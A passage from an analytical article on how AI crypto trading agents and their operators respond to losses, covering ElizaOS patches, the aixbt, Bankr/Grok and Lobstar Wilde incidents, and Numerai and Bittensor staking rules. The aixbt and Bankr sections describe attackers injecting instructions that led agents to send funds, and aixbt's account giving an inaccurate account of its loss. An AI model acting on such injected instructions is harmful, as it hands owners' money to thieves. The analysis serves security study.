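| Rules on which database entries a user can reach | Access control | In 1.6.5, extended in 1.7.1 |
| Minimum trust score for sensitive actions | Access control | Optional |

No documented change repaired the agents' trading judgement. The closest item in the notes for 1.6.5 gives developers more control over the model's settings, including one that affects how varied its answers are. That could alter an agent's trades, but there is no sign in the notes that bad trading prompted the change.

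This is understandable, because people also use the framework for chatbots and social media accounts. A server that reveals a private key to a stranger is faulty whatever the agent is for, but the maintainers can't tell from a losing trade whether the operator wanted a risky bet, the model misread the market or the price simply fell. An operator could add a rule about fees or position size, but it would stay in that operator's harness unless somebody turned it into a plugin that others chose to install.

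Therefore, none of these updates would help the agent from the first section that keeps swapping three tokens in a circle. It would still pay a fee for every swap, even with its secrets encrypted and its server locked.

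## aixbt, Bankr and Lobstar Wilde: what followed three losses

ElizaOS's developers seem to have found the leak of secrets before anyone stole money through it, but the aixbt, Bankr and Lobstar Wilde cases each began with a public loss of real cryptocurrency. The same questions therefore apply to each: what caused the loss, whether the agent behaved differently afterwards, what the developers changed, and what happened to the money.

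### aixbt: an agent that announced a lesson

aixbt is an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets on X. It has its own token, AIXBT, and people who hold the token can use a terminal with the agent's market analysis. On 18 March 2025, the agent sent about 55.5 ETH, worth roughly $100,000, to a stranger. The ether came from what the developers called its simulation wallet, which the agent used to build model portfolios but which held real money.

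According to Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, aixbt's account posted that it "got baited" into making the transfer, but the person who oversees the account, known as rxbt, denied that anyone had tricked the agent. rxbt said an attacker got into a private dashboard and queued two replies, which led to the transfer. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) noted on the day that there was no detailed technical account. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, call the incident a command injection attack, in which an outsider gets a system to run the outsider's commands.

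Both sides could be partly right. The OECD's incident record, *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), mentions both unauthorized access to the dashboard and malicious prompts. An attacker with that access could have given the agent false instructions through a trusted channel. Even a model better at rejecting malicious prompts might then have made the same transfer, because the instructions would have appeared to come from the developers. But rxbt also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since a break-in is less embarrassing for a team that offers traders an AI's judgement than strangers persuading that AI to give away its money.

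The agent's account also called the theft a "hard-learned lesson about automating high-value txns". This is poor evidence of adaptation through memory, because a language model that reads posts about a theft from its own wallet can easily write something regretful whether or not its software stores anything that will affect later transfers. The account also apparently got the amount wrong, giving it as 30 ETH. After rxbt blamed the dashboard, the agent dropped the claim about being baited and told followers to expect better security after a server migration. It may have been repeating what others were saying about the theft.

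To show that aixbt had learned from the theft, one would have to compare how it acted before and after. A tester could send it similar requests at both times, then delete any note it had stored and see whether the old behaviour returned. None of the reports describes such a test, or even a later request that the agent refused.

The Block reports that the developers paused the dashboard, moved to new servers and replaced their keys, and Invezz (2025) adds that they gave the attacker's address to exchanges. Marino and Juels explain that exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money can often identify their customers and stop a payment, so sharing the address can help even though the transfer was final. None of the reports mentions any ether being returned.

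These repairs are sensible after a break-in, but they would do little against a stranger who could persuade the agent to send money. They also don't include a limit on transfer size, which the agent's "lesson" seems to require.

The AIXBT token fell that day by more than 21% according to The Block and by 6.2% according to Invezz. Both give a price of about $0.095 after the fall, so they must have measured it from different starting prices. Invezz reports that the token's total market value had dropped from $755 million in mid-January to $82.5 million. The theft can explain very little of that drop, because even a 21% fall to $82.5 million would have removed only about $22 million, or 3% of the total decline.

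A fall in the token's price is also not a withdrawal of capital. When someone sells the token, the buyer pays the seller, and the agent's wallet holds as much ether as before. The fall may have hurt the developers if they owned tokens, which could have given them a reason to repair the software, but the team said the loss would not affect its work on the project.

### Bankr: a safeguard that disappeared

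Bankr is a service that makes trades for people who request them in ordinary language, for example in a post on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of these accounts belongs to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

*The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) describes how Grok came to have money. On 7 March 2025, a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user launched it through Bankr. Grok's wallet counted as the token's creator, so it received fees whenever people traded DRB. The token reached a market value of $38 million within three days. Later on 7 March, another user manipulated Grok into having about 4 ETH of its fees sent away, worth roughly $8,000 at that month's prices. Bankr's anonymous founder, known as Deployer, then announced that the service would stop responding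 to Grok.

ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* gives a different reason for the change, namely that Grok's suggestions had led to 17 new tokens. But Deployer's explanations were about the money. Peaster quotes a post about safeguarding Grok's future fees, and in The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), Deployer says that Grok was not built to look after a wallet responsibly. The change was therefore at least partly a repair in response to a loss, and it was timely because Grok's wallet had already collected more than half a million dollars in fees by 13 March.

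Fourteen months later, on 4 May 2026, an attacker manipulated Grok into publishing a post that Bankr treated as a payment instruction, and Bankr sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* values them at $150,000 to $200,000, about twenty times as much as the first theft. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports Deployer's explanation that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a fixed rule to ignore replies from Grok, which the developers had not carried over when they rewrote the agent.

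One theft happened before the rule existed and the other after it had disappeared, as one would expect if the rule worked. The thefts also suggest that none of xAI's changes to Grok during those fourteen months were enough to prevent this kind of manipulation.

A rewrite can easily drop a rule like this because the rule has no visible effect when it works. Developers would hear from customers if a new version couldn't place orders, but no customer would complain that Bankr had started answering Grok again. The usual protection against losing the rule again is a regression test, an automatic check that runs on every new version and fails if an old fault has come back. In this case, the test would give the software a payment request in a reply from Grok and confirm that no money moved.

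Bankr's customers also could not keep the old version, because Bankr runs the service itself. A rewrite can therefore remove a safeguard for every customer at once. An ElizaOS operator who never updates, by contrast, misses new repairs but keeps the old ones.

After the theft, Bankr added a stricter block on Grok's account. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* also lists optional controls that let owners restrict which internet addresses have access, limit what connected programs may do, and stop replies on X from triggering transactions. BeInCrypto presents these controls as new, while CryptoSlate says owners already had them.

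These settings would probably not have saved Grok's money in either case. Deployer said the wallet had no administrator at xAI, so there was nobody to switch them on. The new block applies only to Grok's account. If another chatbot on X has a Bankr wallet, an attacker might be able to manipulate it similarly unless its owner has changed the settings. A default limit on transfers to unfamiliar addresses would protect both Grok's wallet and those of other chatbots, although it would inconvenience people who often pay someone new.

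The reports give no sign that either AI system learned from the theft. Grok wrote the post and Bankr's agent carried out the payment, but neither is described as refusing a similar request later. If the new block makes Bankr ignore everything Grok posts, outsiders can't tell whether Bankr's agent would now recognize a suspicious instruction from Grok.

### Who pays when the money comes back

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the recipient sold the DRB tokens soon after the transfer. Deployer said 80% of the funds had come back, which would leave $30,000 to $40,000 missing.

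Accounts differ on why the attacker returned the money. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker may have kept part of it as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a security fault. The DRB Task Force, a group of DRB holders, rejected this description. According to BeInCrypto, the group claims the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details. On either account, the recovery depended on people negotiating after the transfer, and another thief might have kept everything.

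Later in May, an attacker gained access to 14 other Bankr wallets. Bankr halted transactions and promised to reimburse the affected users in full, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*.

No one has established a link between the two incidents. Bankr was still investigating when BeInCrypto reported the breach. If the attacker stole keys or login details, the missing rule about Grok was irrelevant. If the attacker instead found another way to pass false instructions to Bankr's agent, the repair after the first theft was probably too narrow. The short gap between the incidents doesn't favour either explanation.

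Refunds change who has a reason to act after a loss. For an owner, a precaution that would prevent a theft is worth its cost if

$$p\,L\,(1-r)>c$$

where $p$ is the chance of a theft in a given year, $L$ is the amount at risk, $r$ is the share that the owner would get back, and $c$ is the yearly cost of the precaution. Suppose a wallet holds $10,000, the chance of theft is 5%, and the precaution takes $200 worth of the owner's time. With no refund, the owner loses $500 a year on average and should take the precaution. If 80% of any stolen money comes back, the average loss is only $100, and the precaution is no longer worth it. The same calculation applies to moving the money to a safer service. An owner who expects a full refund has little financial reason to leave.

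Bankr promised to reimburse the 14 users itself, which would shift the cost from the owners to the company. That makes owners less likely to withdraw their money, but it gives Bankr, which can repair the software for everybody, a stronger reason to do so. In the earlier theft, the refund came from the attacker, so it reduced the harm without adding financial pressure on Bankr to prevent the next theft. Bankr still had to deal with the bad publicity.

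None of the reports says how much money customers deposited or withdrew after either incident. Blockchain records of flows out of Bankr wallets before and after 4 May might help answer this. The halt in transactions would complicate the comparison, because some owners who wanted to withdraw after the second incident may have had to wait.

### Lobstar Wilde: what the agent forgot

Bankr's developers lost a rule when they rewrote their software. Lobstar Wilde lost track of its own holdings when its developer restarted it.

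Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, a framework for personal AI agents. In February 2026, he gave it an X account and a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana network. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the public goal was to turn this into $1 million. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR in the agent's name. They gave the agent 5% of the supply and arranged for its wallet to receive the token's trading fees. The agent then began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

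On 22 February, a stranger asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to pay for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent everything it had, 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens. HodlFM puts their market value at $441,788, and Pash puts it at $450,000. The agent gave a much lower figure, $250,000, in its post about the mistake, and Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) repeats that figure as the agent's own account. Like aixbt, the agent was a poor source for the size of its loss.

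Pash, who blogs as pashpashpash, explained what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. OpenClaw gives the model its current conversation along with files saved on disk. When a conversation gets too long, the software prompts the agent to save anything important to the files, then summarizes the older messages. This conversation never reached that point, because an entry in it contained a tool name of more than 200 characters and the model's provider rejected every further request. Pash tried to shorten the conversation by hand, but that also required the model, so he had to start a new session.

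The files survived, so the agent kept its personality and its instructions for using its tools. But it had never written down that it owned about 52 million LOBSTAR, so that fact remained only in the old conversation. Pash told the agent to read its past conversations and catch up. It learned about its habit of giving tokens to beggars but missed the tokens it already held. When the stranger asked for help, the agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR, checked its balance, and mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase.

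The restart explains why the agent lost track of its earlier tokens, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent concluded that it had just bought 52 million. At the market price, $320 would have bought about 38,000 tokens, and the agent saw nearly 1,400 times as many. It could have caught the mistake by checking its balance before the purchase or by comparing the number of tokens with the price. A $500 limit per transfer, enforced by the harness, would also have prevented the loss, even with the same gap in the agent's memory.

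HodlFM also reports a suggestion from an X user called Branch that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth roughly 4 SOL, but sent a thousand times as many because of a decimal error. The mistaken amount would then have matched the agent's entire balance by a remarkable coincidence. Pash's account is more convincing because it explains why the agent sent everything, although it depends on his reading of his own logs. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but HodlFM found no public confirmation.

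If Pash is right, this was neither a market loss nor an exploitation loss. The stranger's story may have been false, but the stranger asked for only 4 SOL and did nothing to make the agent misread its balance.

The agent kept giving money away. The same day, it offered strangers $500 each for small tasks, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. It was checking some claims before paying, since it rejected three people who had faked their evidence. But these payments were larger than the gift it had meant to send, and Pash doesn't say whether the agent began checking its balance before each purchase.

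A few days without another such accident also would not show that the agent had learned. The forgotten tokens were gone, so the same misreading could no longer do as much damage. A proper test would be to add tokens to the wallet, restart the agent without telling it about them, and see whether it made the same mistake.

Pash says the fault behind the crash had apparently been fixed before the accident, but he was running an older version of OpenClaw. ElizaOS had the same delay between a repair and its installation. The software still had no way to save important facts before a sudden crash, and Pash describes no new limit on the agent's transfers. According to SolanaFloor, he had earlier advised developers to shape an agent's personality and motivations instead of telling it what not to do.

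### Attention as income

The stranger sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes but received around $40,000, because there were too few buyers to absorb 5% of the supply at the quoted price. The agent would have had the same problem selling quickly, so the $440,000 loss was mostly on paper.

The sale crashed LOBSTAR's price. At the price used for the $441,788 estimate, the token's total value had been nearly $9 million before the transfer. HodlFM reports that it fell to about $600,000 and then quickly recovered to more than $8 million. More people began trading the token as the story spread. SolanaFloor reports that its total value reached about $13 million within 24 hours and that people traded about $42 million worth of it.

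This trading earned fees for the agent. Pash says the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day of the accident, compared with $50,000 three days earlier. He attributes the recovery to the attention the mistake attracted. The timing supports this, but the wallet had also received fees before the accident, and Pash doesn't say how much came in before and after. LOBSTAR was only days old and already popular, so it might have kept growing anyway.

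Even so, the wallet's gain of about $250,000 was roughly six times what the stranger got for the tokens. An investor who looked only at the wallet's balance would have had reason to give the agent more money after its mistake.

aixbt's loss also attracted attention, but there the reported effect was a fall in the token's price. One possible reason is that traders valued aixbt for its market analysis, which a security failure made less trustworthy, whereas people followed Lobstar Wilde largely for entertainment. Lobstar Wilde also earned fees from the volume of trading, so its wallet received money even from people who were selling the token because of the mistake.

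## Numerai and Bittensor: taking money from losing models by rule

Lobstar Wilde's wallet grew after the agent's worst mistake because the attention brought in fees. Numerai and the trading network that Taoshi built on Bittensor tie money to results more directly. Participants put up cryptocurrency, and fixed rules take some of it away when their predictions or trades do badly, whether or not anyone notices the loss and leaves.

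### How Numerai burns a stake

Numerai is a hedge fund that trades stocks on predictions from outside data scientists. They submit predictions each round and can stake NMR, Numerai's own token, on them. According to Numerai's *Staking*, the fund trades on a combined prediction called the Meta Model, which weights each model by its stake. Numerai also scores models with no stake, but they don't influence the fund.

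Since round 1393, which opened on 6 November 2026, the main contest has scored each round over 60 days on two measures. NCORR measures how well the predictions matched later stock returns, and NMMC measures how much they added to the Meta Model. A stake of $S$ gains or loses

$$S\times\mathrm{clip}(8\,\mathrm{NCORR}+32\,\mathrm{NMMC},\,-1,\,2)$$

where "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 2. A participant can therefore triple a round's stake at best and lose all of it at worst. For example, a model with an NCORR of −0.01 and an NMMC of −0.005 gets −0.08 − 0.16 = −0.24, so a stake of 1 NMR shrinks to 0.76. Numerai burns the other 0.24 NMR, which means destroying it. From round 1399, Numerai also planned to reduce the gains, but not the burns, of models whose predictions change a lot over time.

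A bad model loses its stake slowly under these rules. About 64 rounds are open at once, and a participant divides the total stake among them, so a 24% burn in one round costs less than 0.4% of the total. If a model lost 10% of the amount staked in every round and its owner kept restaking the rest, each part of the stake would go through about four rounds in 260 rounds, or about a year. That would leave 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the original amount.

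The owner can also offset burns by keeping spare NMR in their account. If burns push a stake below the amount the owner has set for each round, the software tops it up, so a losing model can keep its full weight until the spare NMR runs out. Nobody can remove NMR from a round before it ends, so an owner who wants to leave has to wait.

If a model keeps restaking, Numerai carries its burn forward as a debt, which the same model's later gains can cancel. The owner can't use the amount owed for new stakes in the meantime, so the model still loses weight unless the owner adds to the stake.

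The *Numeraire Tippening Dashboard*, a third-party site, showed in June 2026 that 353,485 NMR had been burned, or 3.2% of the maximum supply. This total is a little over a quarter of the 1,266,707 NMR then at stake, but it accumulated over the token's whole history. The total doesn't show how many models lost money or how many owners gave up.

### Taoshi's loss limits

Bittensor is a blockchain network on which computers, called miners, compete to do AI work in return for tokens. Fortune (2025) reports that Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019. The network consists of subnets, each with its own task and rules. On subnet 8, which Taoshi built and now calls Vanta, miners submit trading signals for currencies and cryptocurrencies. Other computers, called validators, calculate what those signals would have earned.

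Taoshi's *Proprietary Trading Network*, the subnet's documentation as of late 2025, lists three grounds for eliminating a miner: the miner's account falls more than 10% from its peak, the miner repeatedly copies another miner's trades, or the miner ranks below 25th and fails to return to the top 25 within 30 days. Eliminated miners eventually lose their place on the subnet and their registration fee.

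Miners also put up collateral in ALPHA, the subnet's token. According to *Inside Vanta Network*, an article on the Bittensor news site TAO Daily, each ALPHA gives a miner $500 of trading capacity. New miners go through a challenge of 60 to 90 days, and those who finish outside the top 25 for their type of asset lose their collateral. Miners who pass but later drop out of the top 25 for too long lose a share of their collateral based on how far their account has fallen.

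TAO Daily says most individual miners fail but gives no count. In *How Vanta (Subnet 8) Is Building the Infrastructure*, published around March 2026, the same site reports that the network had burned more than 15,000 ALPHA since November. Each ALPHA backs $500 of trading capacity, so 15,000 would back $7.5 million. The burned tokens could be all the collateral of fifteen miners with $500,000 accounts, or part of the collateral of many more.

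A loss limit of this kind removes volatile traders much more reliably than bad ones. Suppose an agent has no edge, meaning that it neither gains nor loses on average, and its returns have a standard deviation of 3% a day. If its account moves like a random walk and the validators check it continuously, the average time until it falls 10% from its peak is

$$\left(\frac{10}{3}\right)^2\approx 11\text{ days}$$

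An agent that gains 0.1% a day on average, with the same volatility, lasts about 12 days. The agent with no edge lasts 44 days if it halves all its positions. The limit therefore gives a trader a strong reason to take smaller positions, which would have helped the agents on DXAP. But it is a poor test of whether the trader's forecasts are good.

In February 2026, Taoshi launched Vanta Trading, a company that brings many traders onto the subnet through a single miner's slot (Taoshi, 2026). All its accounts are simulated. Traders pay a fee to take a test, and those who pass are paid according to their simulated profits. Firdaus (2026) reviewed the company's rules in October and found that traders had to gain 10% before their account fell 5% below its starting balance. The test also had a daily loss limit of 3% or 5%, but no time limit.

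A random trader would pass the test fairly often. Without trading costs or the daily limit, it would reach +10% before −5% one time in three, and would have a 70% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Trading costs and the daily limit lower these chances, but the cheapest test costs only $33, so an owner can afford to keep trying with the same unskilled bot.

Firdaus reports that Vanta Trading had paid $930,128 to 122 traders by 15 October, but doesn't say how many traders failed. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the successful traders were better or just the lucky ones in a large group.

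### How many participants are AI, and can they return?

The share of AI-driven participants is unknown on both systems. Numerai's data scientists usually make their predictions with machine learning, but that doesn't mean a language model runs the process. Numerai (2026) announced in February that its tools now let participants build "fully agentic research loops", in which an AI agent carries out the research. The number who do so is not public.

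Not every miner on Taoshi's Bittensor subnet is an AI worker, although Learn Bittensor's *Miner* describes miners in general that way. In a press release, Taoshi (2025) invited "top financial traders" to compete, and Vanta Trading accepts people who trade by hand as well as bots. The results therefore can't show how well AI agents do compared with humans, or whether the rules remove more of one than the other.

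A losing model can return to either system. Numerai doesn't expel a model for bad scores, so its owner can stake on it again. On Bittensor, a miner is a registered cryptographic key, and Bittensor's *Mining* explains that each subnet's own software, not the chain, deals with the model that uses the key. The owner of an eliminated miner could register a new key, pay again and run the same model. Taoshi's documentation includes no rule against this. The check for copied trades might catch a model that repeats its old orders, but it's designed to detect miners who copy each other.

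### ContestTrade: what happens when every agent loses

A rule can also move money between agents that belong to the same system. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ContestTrade*, describe a group of research agents that propose trades in Chinese stocks. Each agent starts with its own beliefs about trading, such as that rising prices will keep rising or that they will reverse. The system scores the agents once the results of their proposals are known and uses their recent scores to predict each agent's Sharpe ratio over the next five days. It then divides the capital:

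$$w_i=\frac{\max(0,\hat u_i)}{\sum_j\max(0,\hat u_j)}$$

Here $w_i$ is an agent's share of the money and $\hat u_i$ is its predicted Sharpe ratio. If three agents have predicted ratios of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.4, the first gets 75% of the money, the second 25% and the third nothing.

In a simulation on prices from January to June 2025, the full system gained 52.8%, compared with 32.8% without the contest between research agents. But the contest's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.079 with the agents' later performance, so they predicted the next winners barely better than chance. Zhao and colleagues ran a single test and give no confidence intervals, so much of the 20-point difference may be luck.

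The formula fails when all the agents do badly. If their predictions are −0.5, −1 and −2, every term is zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. Zhao and colleagues don't give a rule for this case, though the obvious one is to hold cash. Even with that rule, the agents would take the first day's losses at their old weights, because the system can't lower an agent's score until after the loss.

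Numerai has a similar problem. If every model loses 20% of its stake, each keeps the same share of the total, so the Meta Model doesn't change. The ranking rule at Taoshi keeps the top 25 miners even if all of them are losing money. Taoshi's 10% loss limit doesn't depend on rank, so it could remove all of them in one crash.

Agents with similar models and news sources are likely to lose together. Wang and Saxena showed three recent language models a fake news headline about a stock they held, and all three sold the whole position. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. In another test with no attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a 9.2% drop to 17.3%.

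The selling in the headline test happened within a single round of decisions, too quickly for a system that ranks agents the next day to stop it. Wang and Saxena found that two controls outside the model, an automatic freeze on orders and a hard limit on losses, prevented both effects.

### The market selection hypothesis

Numerai and Taoshi had to write rules to take money from losing models, but a market may do this without any. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that profitable firms survive and others disappear, so the survivors can look as if they had chosen well even if many were lucky. Friedman (1953), in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates*, similarly argued that speculators who make prices less stable lose money, because on average they must buy when prices are high and sell when they are low. According to the market selection hypothesis, wealth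 therefore moves to traders with more accurate beliefs, who come to determine prices.

The simplest case is a repeated bet on whether a token will go up or down. Two agents, A and B, divide all their money between the two outcomes according to how likely they think each one is. They bet at the same market odds, so after each round the ratio of their wealth changes by

$$\frac{w_A'}{w_B'}=\frac{w_A}{w_B}\times\frac{p_A(s)}{p_B(s)}$$

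where $p_A(s)$ and $p_B(s)$ are the probabilities they gave to the outcome that occurred. This is also how Bayes' rule updates the odds between two theories, so wealth shifts towards an agent exactly as evidence builds up for its beliefs.

Suppose the token really goes up 55% of the time. A believes this, and B thinks the chance is 50%. When the token goes up, A's wealth relative to B's is multiplied by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1. When it goes down, the multiplier is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. The average change in the logarithm is

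$$0.55\ln 1.1+0.45\ln 0.9\approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5% a round. A will eventually hold nearly all the money, though B will often be ahead in the early rounds.

This depends on how the agents bet as well as on what they believe. In *Evolution and Market Behavior*, Blume and Easley (1992) studied traders who all save the same share of their wealth, and found that a trader with accurate beliefs can lose out to one with less accurate beliefs whose bets happen to make wealth grow faster. For example, the wealth of an agent that knows the true odds but bets too cautiously may grow more slowly than that of a bolder agent that is slightly wrong about the odds.

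In a later paper, *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley showed that accuracy matters more if traders choose how much to save and can buy insurance against every possible event. If the economy's total resources also stay within fixed bounds, attitudes to risk no longer affect who survives. For independent events like those in the example, the traders who survive have the highest value of

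$$\ln\beta_i-D(\pi\,\|\,p_i)$$

Here $\beta_i$ measures the trader's patience, and $D(\pi\,\|\,p_i)$ measures how far the trader's beliefs $p_i$ are from the true probabilities $\pi$. In the example, $D$ is 0 for A and 0.005 for B. If A is less patient and spends about half a percent more of its wealth each round than B, its advantage disappears.

Blume and Easley found that when traders can't insure against every risk, those with wrong beliefs can even drive those with accurate ones out of the market. For instance, a mistaken belief may lead a trader to save more, and the extra savings can outweigh the cost of the mistake.

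Markets with AI trading agents are far from the conditions under which selection works best. Most agents can trade only a limited set of tokens or contracts. Their owners add and remove money for reasons unrelated to the agents' forecasts. If many agents run on the same model, as in DX Terminal Pro, moving money between them can't replace that model with a better one.

### How long selection takes

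Even under good conditions, selection between similar agents is slow. Suppose agent A's wealth grows 0.1% a day faster than agent B's, in logarithms, and they start with equal amounts. After a year, A's share of their combined wealth is

$$\frac{e^{0.001\times365}}{1+e^{0.001\times365}}\approx0.59$$

so the split is 59 to 41. An advantage of 0.1% a day is large by the standards of investing, since it adds up to 44% in a year.

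That calculation leaves out luck. If the daily difference between the agents has a standard deviation of 3%, luck can easily hide A's advantage. After $n$ days, the expected gap is $0.1n$ percent, and its standard error is $3\sqrt n$ percent. The gap reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, when

$$0.1n=2\times3\sqrt n$$

which gives $n=3{,}600$ days, or nearly ten years. After one year, there is still a 26% chance that B has more money than A.

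An AI trading agent is unlikely to stay the same for that long. Nof1 replaced some of its models with newer versions within weeks of the first Alpha Arena season. Two models would be long out of use before anyone could tell from their profits and losses which was better.

A fault that loses money on every trade is easier to detect than a slightly worse forecast, because its losses can't be mistaken for bad luck. The agent from the first section that swaps three tokens in a circle loses half its money in two and a half hours if it pays a 2.3% fee and swaps every five minutes. A fault that lets an attacker withdraw funds can empty an account in a single transaction. An agent whose forecasts are only slightly worse can keep its money for years.

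Losing the money doesn't fix the fault in that agent or in others that run the same software. The stolen money also goes to the thief, who may be no better at forecasting prices than the agent was.

### Do deposits follow past returns?

Investors could speed up selection by moving money to successful agents instead of waiting for profits to accumulate. Hyperliquid's vaults, for example, let people put money behind another trader's account. There is little evidence so far on how deposits in such on-chain funds respond to past returns, although researchers could measure it. For each vault and week, they would calculate

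$$\text{net flow}=\frac{V_t-(1+r_t)V_{t-1}}{V_{t-1}}$$

where $V_t$ is the vault's value at the end of the week and $r_t$ is its trading return. If a $1 million vault loses 10% and ends the week with $700,000, trading explains $100,000 of the fall and withdrawals the other $200,000, so the net flow is −20%. Comparing each week's flow with returns in earlier weeks would show whether investors leave after losses.

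The best evidence on how investors respond to losses comes from ordinary funds. *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows* (Sirri and Tufano, 1998) studied US stock funds from 1971 to 1990. Investors put a lot of new money into the funds with the best recent returns but were much slower to leave the worst ones. If people who invest in AI agents behave the same way, lucky agents will attract large deposits while losing agents keep much of their money. On-chain investors might leave faster, because they can often check balances and withdraw at any hour.

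According to the dashboard, the assets in Numerai's own fund had grown from $173 million to $441 million by July 2025. Good performance may have attracted investors, but the increase also includes profits on money already in the fund, so it's important to separate deposits from returns.

Vanta Trading may eventually provide better evidence. Firdaus reports that the company says it copies its best traders with real money, which would send capital to the winners of its simulated tests. It has not published how it holds that money, and there are no figures on how much each trader receives or loses after a bad month.

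Moving money faster also doesn't make past returns more informative. With the same two agents as before, an investor who gave all their money to whichever had the higher return last month would choose the better agent only 57% of the time.

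## Which of the three ways does most

Among the changes measured before and after, patches altered agents' behaviour the most, as long as somebody could find the fault. None of the three did much to improve poor trading judgement. The three are hard to compare because the evidence comes in different units, such as percentages of decisions, basis points and ether, and because memory and patches can overlap.

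### An agent that edits its own rules

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal agent that Zhang has run since August 2026 to trade US stocks and options with simulated money. Each of its strategies is a file of rules, such as selling everything if a price falls below $170. Ordinary code checks the rules against market prices without calling the model. Every night, the model reviews the day and can propose new rules. These come from the agent's reflections, as notes in memory do, but take effect like a software patch.

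For two and a half weeks, Zhang had to approve every change from the nightly review. Zhang took a median of 8.8 hours to decide and approved four of six proposals. For the next five weeks, the software applied changes within about two minutes if they passed automatic checks, such as one confirming that nobody had edited the file in the meantime. It applied all 56 proposals, which added 19 rules. Zhang later removed 11 of those rules, after a median of eight days.

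The agent could change its rules quickly, but it's unclear whether the changes reduced its losses. A removed rule wasn't necessarily a bad one, and Zhang and Li do not report the account's returns.

In the nightly review, the model found one serious error and proposed the right correction. A strategy was supposed to buy only when a position was below 12% of the portfolio. Its rule used the number 12, but the software stored percentages as fractions, with 20% as 0.2, so the limit never applied. But Zhang, not the model, noticed that four strategies had spent days in draft status with their stop-losses switched off.

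### The cases side by side

| Case | Kind of loss | Channel | Effect | Time taken | Reach | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DX Terminal Pro, prompt repairs | None yet; found in testing | Patch | Invented rules fell from 57% to 3% of sell decisions | 24 revisions in three weeks | All 3,505 vaults | Software frozen for 21 days |
| DX Terminal Pro, withdrawals | Market | Capital, cause unclear | 92% of deposited ether withdrawn | By the end of the event | Unknown | Event ended |
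| DXAP, notes | Mostly simulated market | Memory | More writing went with worse results | Ten weeks | Each agent's own file | A deleted strategy persisted for weeks |
| DXAP, stop and target | Mostly simulated market | Patch (estimate) | +39 basis points per position | From the opening order | 6,400 positions | Not tested live |
| Memory tests by Wu and colleagues | Simulated market | Memory | No clear gain from earlier methods | Up to 149 decisions | One portfolio per test | No lasting benefit found |
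| Zhang's agent | Simulated market | Memory and patch | 19 rules added | About two minutes each | One agent | 11 rules later removed |
| ElizaOS, leaked secrets | None reported | Patch | Leak closed | About a week | Operators who updated | A related leak remained |
| ElizaOS, false memories | Exploitation, in tests | Further training | Successful attacks fell from 85.1% to 1.7% | Not reported | One test model | Untested on new attacks |
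| aixbt | Exploitation | Patch | Not measured | Began the same day | One agent | Unknown |
| Bankr and Grok | Exploitation | Patch | Bankr ignored Grok | Days | One X account | Lost in a rewrite |
| Lobstar Wilde | Accident | None shown | Wallet gained about $250,000 | Three days | One agent | Unknown |
| Numerai | Poor predictions | Capital, by rule | Up to a whole round's stake | 60 days per round | Every staked model | Owner can stake again |
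| Taoshi | Simulated market | Capital, by rule | Elimination after a 10% fall | Depends on volatility | Every miner | Owner can register again |

This collection of cases probably makes patches look more important than they are. Developers have good reasons to publicize a repair, though less reason if it failed, and journalists write about thefts. An owner who quietly takes $500 out of a losing agent tells nobody why. The blockchain may record the withdrawal, but someone has to match it with the agent's results.

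Token prices can't fill this gap. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) studied 11 AI-agent projects on Solana that had both a token and a public treasury, the wallet holding the project's investments. By February 2026, the treasuries were $34.3 million in profit, while the tokens' 925,323 holders had lost a total of $191.7 million. At one project, Truth Terminal, the treasury had lost money while token holders were ahead overall.

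In a partly overlapping group of ten projects, treasuries usually peaked in value after the token's price did. Yu and colleagues interpret this as money arriving after speculation had peaked. A falling token price is therefore poor evidence that investors left because an agent traded badly. In November 2025, aixbt's token still had 421,080 holders, although the agent's traceable assets were worth only $3,393.

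### Speed, reach, precision and durability

Memory can be the fastest way to adapt, since an agent can write a note before its next decision. Patches usually take days, though a developer who runs the service can install them for everyone at once. An owner can sometimes withdraw money in a single transaction, but working out which agent deserves the money is much harder.

Patches have the widest reach because they also protect agents that haven't had a loss. Small details of a harness can influence a whole fleet. DXAP agents saw lists of the three tokens with the largest recent gains, the three with the largest losses and the three most traded. Barton and colleagues estimate that, at the cutoff for the list of gainers, appearing on that list made agents 1.75 times as likely to choose a token. A developer could redirect many purchases by changing that list. This wouldn't necessarily improve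 results, because the agents' choices had no measurable edge.

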